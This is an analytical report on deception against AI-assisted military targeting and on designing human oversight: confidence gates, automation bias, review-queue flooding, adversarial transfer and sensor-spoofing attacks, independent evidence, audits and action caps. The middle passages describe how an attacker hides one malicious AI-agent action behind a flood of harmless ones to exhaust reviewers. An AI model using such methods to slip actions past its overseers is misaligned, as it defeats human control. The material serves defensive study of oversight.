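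In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These shares include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many where the person's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

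Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. The trust is well judged if the tests resemble the battlefield, but good results on ordinary aircraft are weak evidence of how the adviser will handle decoys.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If analysts can approve a target with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, they will probably approve more bad targets.

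In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the errors, and people could often have caught them from the evidence they had. A deceiver would try to choose errors that look right to both the person and the machine.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) identifies three failures. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft failed, as it had in many exercises. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the classification. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

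After that, the Army kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April, a battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire immediately. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. This is a weaker example of automation bias, because the operator believed a false track but may not have meant to shoot.

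These two mistakes were 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The error rate was tiny when measured against every friendly aircraft that could have come within a Patriot's view. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon task force estimated that there were millions of possible encounters. A designer who tests a gate on all sightings can therefore measure a very low error rate for a system that is often wrong when it fires.

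The Patriot systems made these mistakes when no one was attempting deception, but an enemy who could imitate the readings of an incoming missile might have caused the same ones on purpose.

Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

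### Filling the queue

Five analysts who work eight hours a day and take eight minutes per case can review 300 cases a day. If 900 arrive, they can cut each review to 2 minutes 40 seconds, or keep to eight minutes and leave 600 unread. If they choose the 300 at random, a real launcher in the queue has a one in three chance of being reviewed that day.

Reviewing the cases in order is no better. The backlog grows by 600 cases a day. After three days it is 1,800, and a new case waits six days, by which time a mobile launcher will have moved.

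The enemy could produce the extra 600 cases a day with fifty real trucks. It could repaint them in an under-confidence attack, which lowers their scores, and drones might photograph each truck twelve times a day.

Flooding can also help decoys through the gate, because commanders with an overflowing queue will be tempted to lower the threshold. Moving it from 0.90 to 0.80 would shorten the queue but also let through a mediocre decoy that scores 0.85.

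Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a flooding attack on the person who approves an AI coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then gets tired. After that, the chance of judging review number *n* correctly is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 25)

with a minimum of 0.2. An attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the guard refers 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 of them put 44 cases ahead of the malicious one. It is then the 45th review, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If the guard refers only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 before the attack has any chance of working.

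More human review can make a system less safe. In the same model, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action went to the reviewer, compared with 42% at the best setting, which referred 64% of all actions.

This result follows from the fatigue formula, which Turan assumed and did not fit to data on real people. The 125 test actions were also deliberately difficult. Referring fewer actions to reviewers helps only if the malicious one is still referred. If the guard were confidently wrong about that action, it would let it through, and the attacker would not need to flood the reviewers.

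Hiring more reviewers delays overload for less time than one might expect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers review work that grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. If the work grows by 50% a year, a team with twice the capacity it needs today reaches its limit in 1.7 years, unless it keeps growing. Cutting the work's growth rate to 25% extends that to 3.1 years. These figures assume ordinary growth in the use of AI, but an enemy can triple the queue overnight.

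Overload may not be obvious from the outside, because a record of 900 approvals a day looks the same whether or not anyone read the cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls overload "oversight saturation" and warns that repeated approvals can become a reflex long before a failure exposes the problem.

### False alarms before surprise attacks

People can also learn to ignore real alarms after many false ones. The data behind *Deception Maxims* allow a rough check on 224 engagements.

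| | Engagements | Surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a false alarm | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| No false alarm | 198 | 132 | 67% |

If false alarms made no difference, about 17 of the 26 engagements in the first row would have ended in surprise. More than that did, which fits the idea that defenders stop listening to warnings after a few false alarms.

But these figures, like the deception figures from the same data, cover only selected cases that ended in battle, so they can't show how often an attack follows a false alarm. Historians may also search harder for earlier alarms when a battle began with a surprise. And some "false" alarms may have been accurate warnings of an attack that the enemy then postponed, in which case the defenders lost faith in a good source.

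The danger with a gate is that analysts get used to one kind of referral. If they have cleared 200 striped trucks in a row, they will probably look less carefully at the next one, even if it carries a launcher.

### What does human approval add?

People can see through some disguises that defeat a classifier, such as stripes on a truck. They can also use knowledge not in the sensor data. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

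Scharre uses this Soviet false alarm to argue for keeping a person in the decision. But the alarm was an accident, and its implausible size revealed that it was false. Someone faking an attack would have tried to match what Soviet officers expected. People have always been the main target of military deception, and Whaley's cases show how often it has worked.

Scharre also argues that if a weapon must wait for approval before each shot, a person who notices that something has gone wrong can stop it before the next one. This argument doesn't depend on people being good judges of individual targets. An autonomous weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose it takes an hour to discover that a weapon is attacking decoys. A weapon that fires once a minute will have made 60 mistakes by then, while one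 that waits ten minutes for each approval will have made 6.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that approving strikes during combat gives people real control. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes how American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. No AI was involved. Cummings argues that time pressure makes people overlook relevant information. She would have people choose targets and conditions in advance, and would require proof that a weapon identifies targets better than people do.

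In 2019, Cummings still wanted people to identify moving targets, because vision software failed on vehicles in unusual positions. Software has improved since then, but however good it gets, certification tests can only show that it beats people on the test cases, and an enemy will look for other cases.

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro questions whether soldiers would judge threats better than a model. He gives the example of a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. Soldiers would judge the van by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that a model can learn those cues if they are reliable, and that a tired soldier's intuition is no better than the model if they aren't. He answers the objection that battles are too novel for a model by asking why one person under extreme pressure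 would do better.

Santoro wants commanders to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. During operations, people would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing individual decisions. US policy does not rule this out, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike. Santoro also thinks military law can extend its existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intent to the people who design and buy the system.

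His argument is strongest when the operator has seconds to decide and sees only the data the machine has. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who must choose from a list of targets that a drone's AI keeps supplying, and who could easily miss a mislabeled civilian aircraft. His argument is much weaker when the operator can wait and call a unit near the van, because the operator may then learn something that no model could have worked out from the video.

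Monitoring the whole system also protects less against deception than against breakdowns, because decoys that pass the gate barely change the gate's coverage or the length of the review queue.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. She notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch more safely. But she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to improve human judgement, since they control their own training and equipment testing. The West Point results give this some support, although the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. None of that training is known to have included an opponent who was manipulating the AI's advice.

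## Evidence the adversary does not control

A reviewer who sees only the drone's video can fall for the same decoy as the classifier. A sounder design lets the machine act alone only when it has both a high confidence score and evidence that the enemy can't easily fake, such as a reading from a different kind of sensor or a coded reply from a friendly aircraft.

### Jones's lemma

The basic principle, Jones's lemma, comes from R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but the target is more likely to believe the lie when the deceiver controls more of those channels.

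Jones illustrated the first half with chaff, strips of metal foil that aircraft drop to create false radar echoes. Chaff worked best against a defender whose only sensor was radar on one frequency. Strips that give strong echoes on one radar band give weak, fuzzy ones on another, and they drift with the wind instead of flying like an aircraft.

His other example was naval mines. The most successful ones exploded only when they detected a ship's magnetism, sound and water pressure at the same time. To set one off, a minesweeper would have to imitate all three, which would make it very similar to a ship.

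In the Normandy deception, the Allies controlled the dummy equipment, the radio traffic and the spies. Suppose an analyst thinks a landing at beach A is 20% likely, then receives three reports, each three times as likely if A is the target as if it is not. Treating the reports as independent raises the estimate to 87%. If one deceiver wrote all three, they deserve no more weight together than a single report, which would raise the estimate to 43%.

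In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones advised intelligence services to use more channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that a false signal would not match a real one.

### Three checks

Suppose a system acts on a launcher only if the object passes a camera check, an infrared check and a radar check, and a decoy passes each with probability 0.6. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all three is

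0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

But if one trick defeats all three together, such as putting out a real launcher that no longer works, the chance that a decoy gets through is still 0.6. A designer who wrongly assumed independence would expect about 22 of 100 decoys to get through, when 60 would.

Extra checks also make a real launcher more likely to fail at least one. If it passes each of three independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all three 86% of the time.

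Even independent checks may not be enough. In this example, a launcher is about four times as likely as a decoy to pass all three. With 50 launchers and 150 decoys, passing all three raises the confidence that an object is real from 25% to only 57%. Exceeding 90% would take eight such checks, and a third of the real launchers would fail at least one of them. If only 20% of decoys passed each check, three checks would raise the confidence to 97%, so a few checks that are hard to fake are more useful than many that are easy to fake.

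The way a system combines its sensor scores also matters. Suppose an object scores 0.99 on camera, 0.98 on infrared and 0.75 on radar. The average is 0.91, which passes a gate at 0.90 and hides the lower radar score. A rule that every sensor must score at least 0.80 would send the object to a person.

The enemy will also adapt to the defender's choice of sensors. *Games, deception, and Jones' Lemma* models this as a game between a player who deploys a sensor network and an opponent who can use deception. In a simple version, the defender can check each object with only one of three sensors, and the enemy can fake only one signature. If the defender always uses radar, the enemy fakes the radar signature and every decoy passes. Picking a sensor at random for each object reduces that to a third of decoys on average.

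### A second model is weak corroboration

The easiest extra check is to run a second neural network on the same image, but attacks often transfer between networks. An attacker can alter an image to fool a network they own, called a surrogate, and then use that image against a network they have never had access to. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that such alterations also cause high-confidence errors, so both networks may be confident in a wrong answer.

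Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images by up to 16/255 per pixel to fool one network, then tested the altered images on seven others. A basic attack fooled the other networks on 8% to 37% of images, depending on the network. One of the best newer attacks fooled them on 46% to 85%.

These figures count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. If a gate requires both networks to agree, the attacker has to make them give the same wrong label, which is harder.

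A deepfake detector has only two possible answers, "real" and "fake", so two detectors that are both wrong about an image always agree. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors that varied in network design, pretraining and training data. They altered fake images to fool one detector and measured how often another detector that had caught the original fake accepted the altered version as real. The average rate was 7% for one type of attack and 20% for another.

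An attacker with many surrogates could do much better. For 64% of the fakes, at least one altered version fooled the target, even when no surrogate shared the target's exact design or had been trained on all the fake images used to train the target. The 64% is an upper bound, because a real attacker might not know which version to send.

Attacks transferred more often between similar detectors. The increase varied by type of attack, reaching as much as 22 percentage points for a shared design, 21 for shared pretraining and 19 for shared training data. Two military classifiers adapted from the same public model may therefore be poor checks on each other, even if different companies sell them.

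A second model still has some value. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, and the attacks on confidence scores by Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not transfer to other models. The same team found that a separate verifier remains reliable only while attackers cannot reach it. The defender needs extra computing and, to make the models truly different, a second set of training data. But a second model cannot expose a wooden decoy launcher if both models receive the same convincing picture.

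### Different physics

A sensor that measures a different physical property is a better check. Painted wood can look like a launcher to a camera, but the decoy also needs metal to fool radar and a heater to fool an infrared sensor. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) recommends giving AI surveillance systems several ways to check their results against the facts on the ground, because opponents can fool image recognition.

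Different sensors can share a weakness. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tests the assumption that an attacker can't fool all of a self-driving car's sensors at once. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, and an object's shape affects both its LiDAR readings and its appearance on camera. The researchers optimised a shape that made the driving software miss the object on both sensors, then 3D-printed it and confirmed the effect with real devices.

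*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a later attack in which reflecting objects, if placed correctly, can hide a vehicle from LiDAR, camera and radar together. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports another that sent false laser signals to the LiDAR and compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. The camera did not expose the false signals because they were consistent with its view.

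Most of these attacks hide a real object, whereas a decoy has to produce a convincing signature on every sensor. Requiring all sensors to agree makes decoys harder to build but disguise easier. If a disguise defeats each of three independent sensors 30% of the time, it defeats at least one 66% of the time. When that happens, the machine doesn't act alone, and the case goes into the reviewers' queue. The defender also has to buy and carry the extra sensors, which may be impossible on a cheap drone.

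### Two sensors for nuclear warning

For decades, the US system for detecting nuclear missile attacks has used two kinds of sensors that rely on different physics. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes how satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor and ground radars track the missile itself some minutes later. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the United States still requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory strike.

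On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses such warnings. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, radar sites reported no attack to the warning centre.

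The next false alarms came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. The chip randomly replaced zeros with twos in messages that gave the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. Within about two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. A few minutes later, the display showed 2,020. The same fault caused a second alert on 6 June.

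Jones described each channel as a chain of links that process information and pass it on. The errors from the simulation and the chip both entered this chain after the satellites and radars. Two independent sensors offer little protection if their results go through one computer and the user sees only that computer's output.

In June 1980, officers could also see the sensor readings directly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, says duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false because there were no sensor readings. But the alert on 3 June lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that operators gave the faulty display too much weight and should have ended the alerts much earlier.

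Hart and Goldwater took a milder view. They considered it prudent to start the engines, since bombers would have had only minutes to escape, and said the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Officers rejected the false missile warnings of June 1980 because the sensors showed no attack, the missile counts followed no logical pattern, and different command posts received different counts. A competent enemy faking an attack would have sent every command post the same plausible counts, leaving only the sensor readings to expose the fake.

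After the alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to other command posts, so it added a display that showed this. GAO put the cost of the eventual fixes at over $16 million.

An enemy can defeat the two-sensor rule only by faking both an infrared launch signature and a matching radar track, or by breaking into the system downstream of both sensors. The defender must pay for satellites and radars and wait for the second reading. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US instruction that accepts more false reports of shorter-range missiles, because troops in their path have too little time to wait for certainty. Such a false report sends soldiers to shelter, which does much less harm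 than starting a nuclear war.

New software could remove the check that worked in 1980. In a fictional scene in War on the Rocks, a warning officer's machine-learning tools indicate a missile but no longer show him the raw sensor data. He has less than two minutes to assess the warning and has nothing to compare it with.

### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action meant to convey a message, and a liar can usually send it as easily as an honest person. An index is evidence that seems tied to a real capability or intention, so it is hard to fake. Maurin's false radio call was a signal, while the Russians' search of the trench was an index of their presence, because only troops nearby could search it.

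A launcher's shape and paint are close to signals, because a carpenter can copy them in a decoy. Better indices include the heat of a running engine, deep tracks in soft ground and regular fuel deliveries.

Suppose an enemy with 50 launchers has $1 million to spend on decoys. At $10,000 each, it can build 100 that match a launcher on camera, so the correct confidence that an apparent launcher is real is 33%. If the gate also requires the right heat, vibration and radar return, a convincing decoy might cost $200,000. The enemy can then afford only five, so the correct confidence rises to 91%, even though the gate still can't detect a decoy that gives the same readings as a launcher.

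Jervis also warned that deceivers can learn which indices observers trust and fake them. Crews do this when they move parts on Ukraine's dummy Patriots, and Chinese military writers propose copying a vehicle's heat, radar and vibration signatures together. Defenders can respond by keeping secret which indices they use and changing them often. Checking an index can also take too long, because a pattern such as regular fuel deliveries takes days to observe and a mobile launcher may leave within minutes.

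### Coded replies from friendly forces

Cryptography can provide evidence that is almost impossible to fake. For example, a radar site sends an aircraft an unpredictable coded challenge, and equipment on board uses a secret key to compute the reply. An enemy without the key can't work out the right reply, and a recording of an old reply won't match a new challenge.

A valid reply to an identification query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence does not prove that it is hostile. The equipment may have failed, the crew may have loaded the wrong key, or the aircraft may be civilian. Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass a battery, of which 950 are friendly, 30 civilian and 20 hostile, and that 98% of the friendly aircraft reply correctly and none of the others do. The silent aircraft are then 19 friendly, 30 civilian and 20 hostile, so only 29% of them are hostile. If jamming cuts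 the friendly reply rate to 80%, the hostile share falls to 8%.

A gate can safely use a valid identification reply to stop an attack but should never treat silence as permission to fire. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly British Tornado whose identification system had failed.

To pass as friendly, an enemy has to steal a key, capture working equipment, or relay the challenge to a real friendly aircraft and return its answer in time. The defender has to equip every vehicle and distribute new keys safely. Replying can also reveal an aircraft's position. In the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device that triggered German identification sets and homed in on their replies.

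Cryptography can also protect data on its way from a sensor to a classifier. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD added checksums, which are numbers computed from a message to reveal accidental changes. A forger can compute a new checksum for an altered message but can't produce a valid digital signature without the secret key. If the camera signed each image internally, an attacker could not later alter the pixels without detection. Signing would not help against a painted wooden dummy in front of the lens, because the camera would sign the photo of the dummy as it would any other.

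### Treating deception as a hypothesis

Intelligence analysts can also look for deception by reasoning differently about the evidence they already have. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. Heuer advised them not to dismiss deception just because they had seen no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs.

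Here is how the method might apply to a launcher that a drone finds in the open an hour after an artillery attack:

| Evidence | If it is real | If it is a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a launcher on video | Expected | Expected |
| Still in the open after firing | Unlikely | Expected |
| No fresh tracks | Unlikely | Expected |
| Warm engine | Expected | Possible, with a heater |

The video may have a confidence score of 0.97, but it doesn't help distinguish a real target from a decoy, because we would expect the same video from either. The tracks and the engine are more useful because a decoy would normally lack them. To defeat this analysis, the enemy has to add that evidence to the decoy.

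A vague suspicion of deception can explain any evidence, including evidence against it. Analysts can avoid this by specifying what the enemy would have had to do. For example, if the enemy parked a wooden dummy at a site last night, it should give off no engine heat and leave only shallow marks in the ground, and analysts can check for both.

Experiments give little support for the method as a whole. In 2018 the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging several analysts' estimates substantially improved accuracy. An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced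 bias towards a favoured hypothesis only in people without analysis experience. The 2018 task had no opponent planting evidence, so it did not test whether listing deception as a hypothesis helps analysts detect it.

The method also takes too long for a queue in which each case gets eight minutes. It is better suited to a few large decisions, such as whether to move a division or trust a new source.

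Jones described a case in which suspicion of deception led to a useful check. In December 1943, Britain asked the United States for help against the V-1, a German flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff wondered whether Germany had planted the evidence to distract the Allies from preparing for Normandy. They agreed to help if their own expert could see everything behind the British assessment. Jones resented this but opened his files to the physicist H. P. Robertson, who was convinced within an hour that the evidence was genuine. The first V-1s hit London six months later.

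## Choosing what people review without relying on the score

Checking a target against evidence the enemy does not control takes time and extra sensors, so nobody can do it for every case. A confidence gate selects cases to check by their score, which an attacker can raise. Designers can instead select cases at random, by what the machine is about to do, or by how much it has done since the last check.

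### Review by consequence

Review by consequence requires a person to approve certain acts in advance, usually lethal or irreversible ones, whatever the confidence score. A decoy that scores 0.99 gets the same review as a blurry truck that scores 0.50.

The rule has to depend on the act, because an enemy can manipulate the machine's view of the target. If a system needed approval only for strikes on vehicles with people inside, the enemy could try to make an occupied vehicle look empty. Firing a missile is irreversible whatever it hits. An army might divide the acts like this:

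| Act | Can people undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Point another sensor at an object | Yes | Random audit |
| Mark a tank on a shared map | Yes, until someone acts on it | Random audit, plus a check before any strike |
| Fire a $2,500 interceptor at a drone | No, but a mistake is usually cheap | Limit on the number of shots |
| Strike a vehicle | No | Approval every time |

Several reversible acts can together lead to an irreversible one. A hundred false tanks on a map could lead a commander to move a brigade, even though an analyst could delete any of them in seconds. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes stricter oversight even for systems that only give advice, if they need machine learning to work, carry the risks that come with it, and contribute to decisions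 about lethal force. The proposal doesn't rely on labels such as "human in the loop", because the same drone may ask for permission on one mission and attack by itself on another.

Review by consequence also adds work. Decoys no longer get past people unseen, but they can overload the queue. Suppose 40 of the 700 sightings that the gate accepts each day would lead to a strike. The gate already refers 300 sightings, so people would have 340 to review. If the enemy adds 100 decoy tanks, the total could reach 440. At eight minutes each, those would take about 59 hours, and the five analysts have 40 hours between them.

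Reviewers are already prone to automation bias, and when overloaded they may approve whatever the machine suggests. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites Lavender, an Israeli system that produced target lists during the war in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine and Local Call, operators under pressure to strike quickly relied on lists they could not properly verify.

### What the rules required in late 2026

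Neither US policy nor the UN talks had produced a general rule that a person must approve every strike. US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls the directive deliberately flexible because it does not specify when people should exercise that judgment. A commander could do so by approving each target, or by choosing an area and a type of target in advance. Santoro says that in practice the directive has encouraged the armed forces to put the human check at the moment of action.

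The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where 128 countries decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but did not require approval of each strike. It said states should limit the target types, duration, area and number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.

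The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after removing several safeguards. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares the report with a June draft.

| Provision | June draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of autonomous attacks | Yes | No |
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | No |
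| Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Yes | No |
| Wording on the human role | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |

Israel argued that the law of war requires a reasonable estimate of harm based on the information available before an attack, but does not require knowing a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the ban on unpredictable effects redundant. Austria replied that the ban reflected existing law and that no delegation had objected to it before.

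Losing traceability matters most for audits. At the talks, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Without those records, an auditor can't find out what inputs the weapon had when it fired.

Hankyoreh 21 also reports that the experts dropped a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission without human approval. Some version of the rule may have survived, because a United Nations transcript from hours before the adoption shows Turkey interpreting a paragraph on "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being".

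The new word order leaves room for argument about who exercises control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece accepted the change because it thought the text still made clear that humans exercise control, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey said the phrase does not require constant, direct human control.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could cover many systems with a confidence gate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without its operator intervening. A system that can fire by itself when its confidence is above a threshold has that capability, even if it refers most cases to people. A system probably also has it if operators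 can switch off its approval rule, as they could on the Patriot that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted limits on targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about a July draft, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. These limits would also reduce the harm from deception, because a weapon that attacked a decoy tank would mostly waste ammunition, provided no civilians were nearby.

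Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not reflect all the progress made. Seven countries then proposed starting negotiations, but the convention's review conference did not agree. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia left open whether any future rules would be binding.

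### Random audits

In a random audit, people check a fixed share of the cases that the machine decided alone. Each of these cases has the same chance of selection, so raising a decoy's score from 0.91 to 0.99 does not make it less likely to be audited.

The table shows a 5% audit in the running example. The audited sample is expected to contain 5% of the wrong cases the gate accepted.

| | Before | With 100 decoys |
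|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the gate | 700 | 800 |
| Wrong among the accepted | 7 | 107 |
| Cases audited | 35 | 40 |
| Errors the audit should find, on average | 0.35 | 5.35 |
| Chance of finding three or more errors | 0.4% | 92% |

An alarm set at three errors would sound on about one ordinary day in 260, but on most days with 100 decoys.

A daily audit is much less likely to detect a small deception. With eight decoys, enough to double the selective risk, the audit would find 0.75 errors on average, and the chance of finding three or more is about 4%. If the enemy used eight decoys every day, combining a month of audits would help, because they would find about 22 errors on average instead of the 10 or 11 expected without decoys. But an enemy who used eight decoys on one important day would probably escape detection.

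All these figures assume that the auditors can learn the truth. Suppose they watch only the drone's video and recognise one decoy in ten. They would find 0.85 errors on average among 40 cases and estimate an error rate of about 2%, when the real rate is 13.4%. An audit therefore needs evidence beyond the video, such as an infrared reading or a visit by a patrol. It may be possible to collect this evidence for 40 cases a day but not for 800.

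Some cases will stay unresolved, as many of NATO's claimed tank strikes in Kosovo did. If auditors confirm 24 of 40 cases, find 3 errors and can't settle the other 13, the error rate in the sample is between 7.5% and 40%. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give 11%, which is misleading if decoys are harder to check than real vehicles.

The auditors should draw the sample after the machine has decided, so that neither the enemy nor their own colleagues can predict it. They must also include cases that look obvious. If they left out cases scoring above 0.98, they would miss the enemy's best decoys, which the gate also passes without review.

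### Whom audits deter

Game theorists study audits as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. Suppose a cheat gains *b* if nobody notices and loses *c* if caught, and the inspector checks each case with probability *p*. Cheating is worth, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *c*

Honesty is worth zero, so cheating stops paying once

*p* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *c*)

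A contractor might save $10,000 by faking a test result and lose $190,000 if caught. The audit rate needed to deter this is 10,000 / (10,000 + 190,000), or 5%. Audits can deter suppliers who fake test results, units that exaggerate their successes, and lenders that make a model report falsely low confidence about certain applicants.

An enemy at war has much less to lose. Suppose a $10,000 decoy can draw a $500,000 missile. If we count the missile as the enemy's gain, the decoy earns $490,000 when it works and loses $10,000 when auditors expose it. The threshold is

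490,000 / (490,000 + 10,000) = 98%

Even this holds only if the audit takes place before the missile is fired. If auditors find the decoy afterwards, the enemy keeps the gain, and no audit rate would deter the enemy. The defender can still learn from the audit how often the machine is wrong.

Exposure costs the enemy more if it ruins a method for later use. If that later use would have been worth another $2 million, the threshold falls to about 20%. But by Axelrod's argument about saved deceptions, the enemy may then save the method for an important day, and every audit before then will find nothing.

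Inspectors also have to decide whether an audit is worth its cost. If an audit costs $50 and catching a cheat saves $10,000, auditing is worthwhile only when more than 0.5% of cases involve cheating. After several months of finding little or no cheating, a manager may conclude that the rate is below this and cancel the audits, which makes cheating profitable again. Committing to an audit rate in advance guards against this.

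### Limits on what the machine may do between checks

An action cap stops the machine after a set number of acts until people have checked the results. If the cap is 20 missiles at $500,000 each, a deception can waste at most $10 million before the first check. The limit holds even if every score is 0.99 and the designers never imagined the trick, as long as the counter works separately from the classifier.

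The check slows the system down. If it takes two hours to check 20 strikes, the system can make at most 10 an hour on average. If the check relies on the same poor video as the strikes, it will miss the mistakes and allow another 20 missiles to be released.

A cap on the number of acts may allow one disastrous act. In the earlier example of 999 small decisions and one worth 999 units, capping the total worth of decisions between checks at 50 units would send the large one to a person, but only if someone had correctly identified its importance beforehand.

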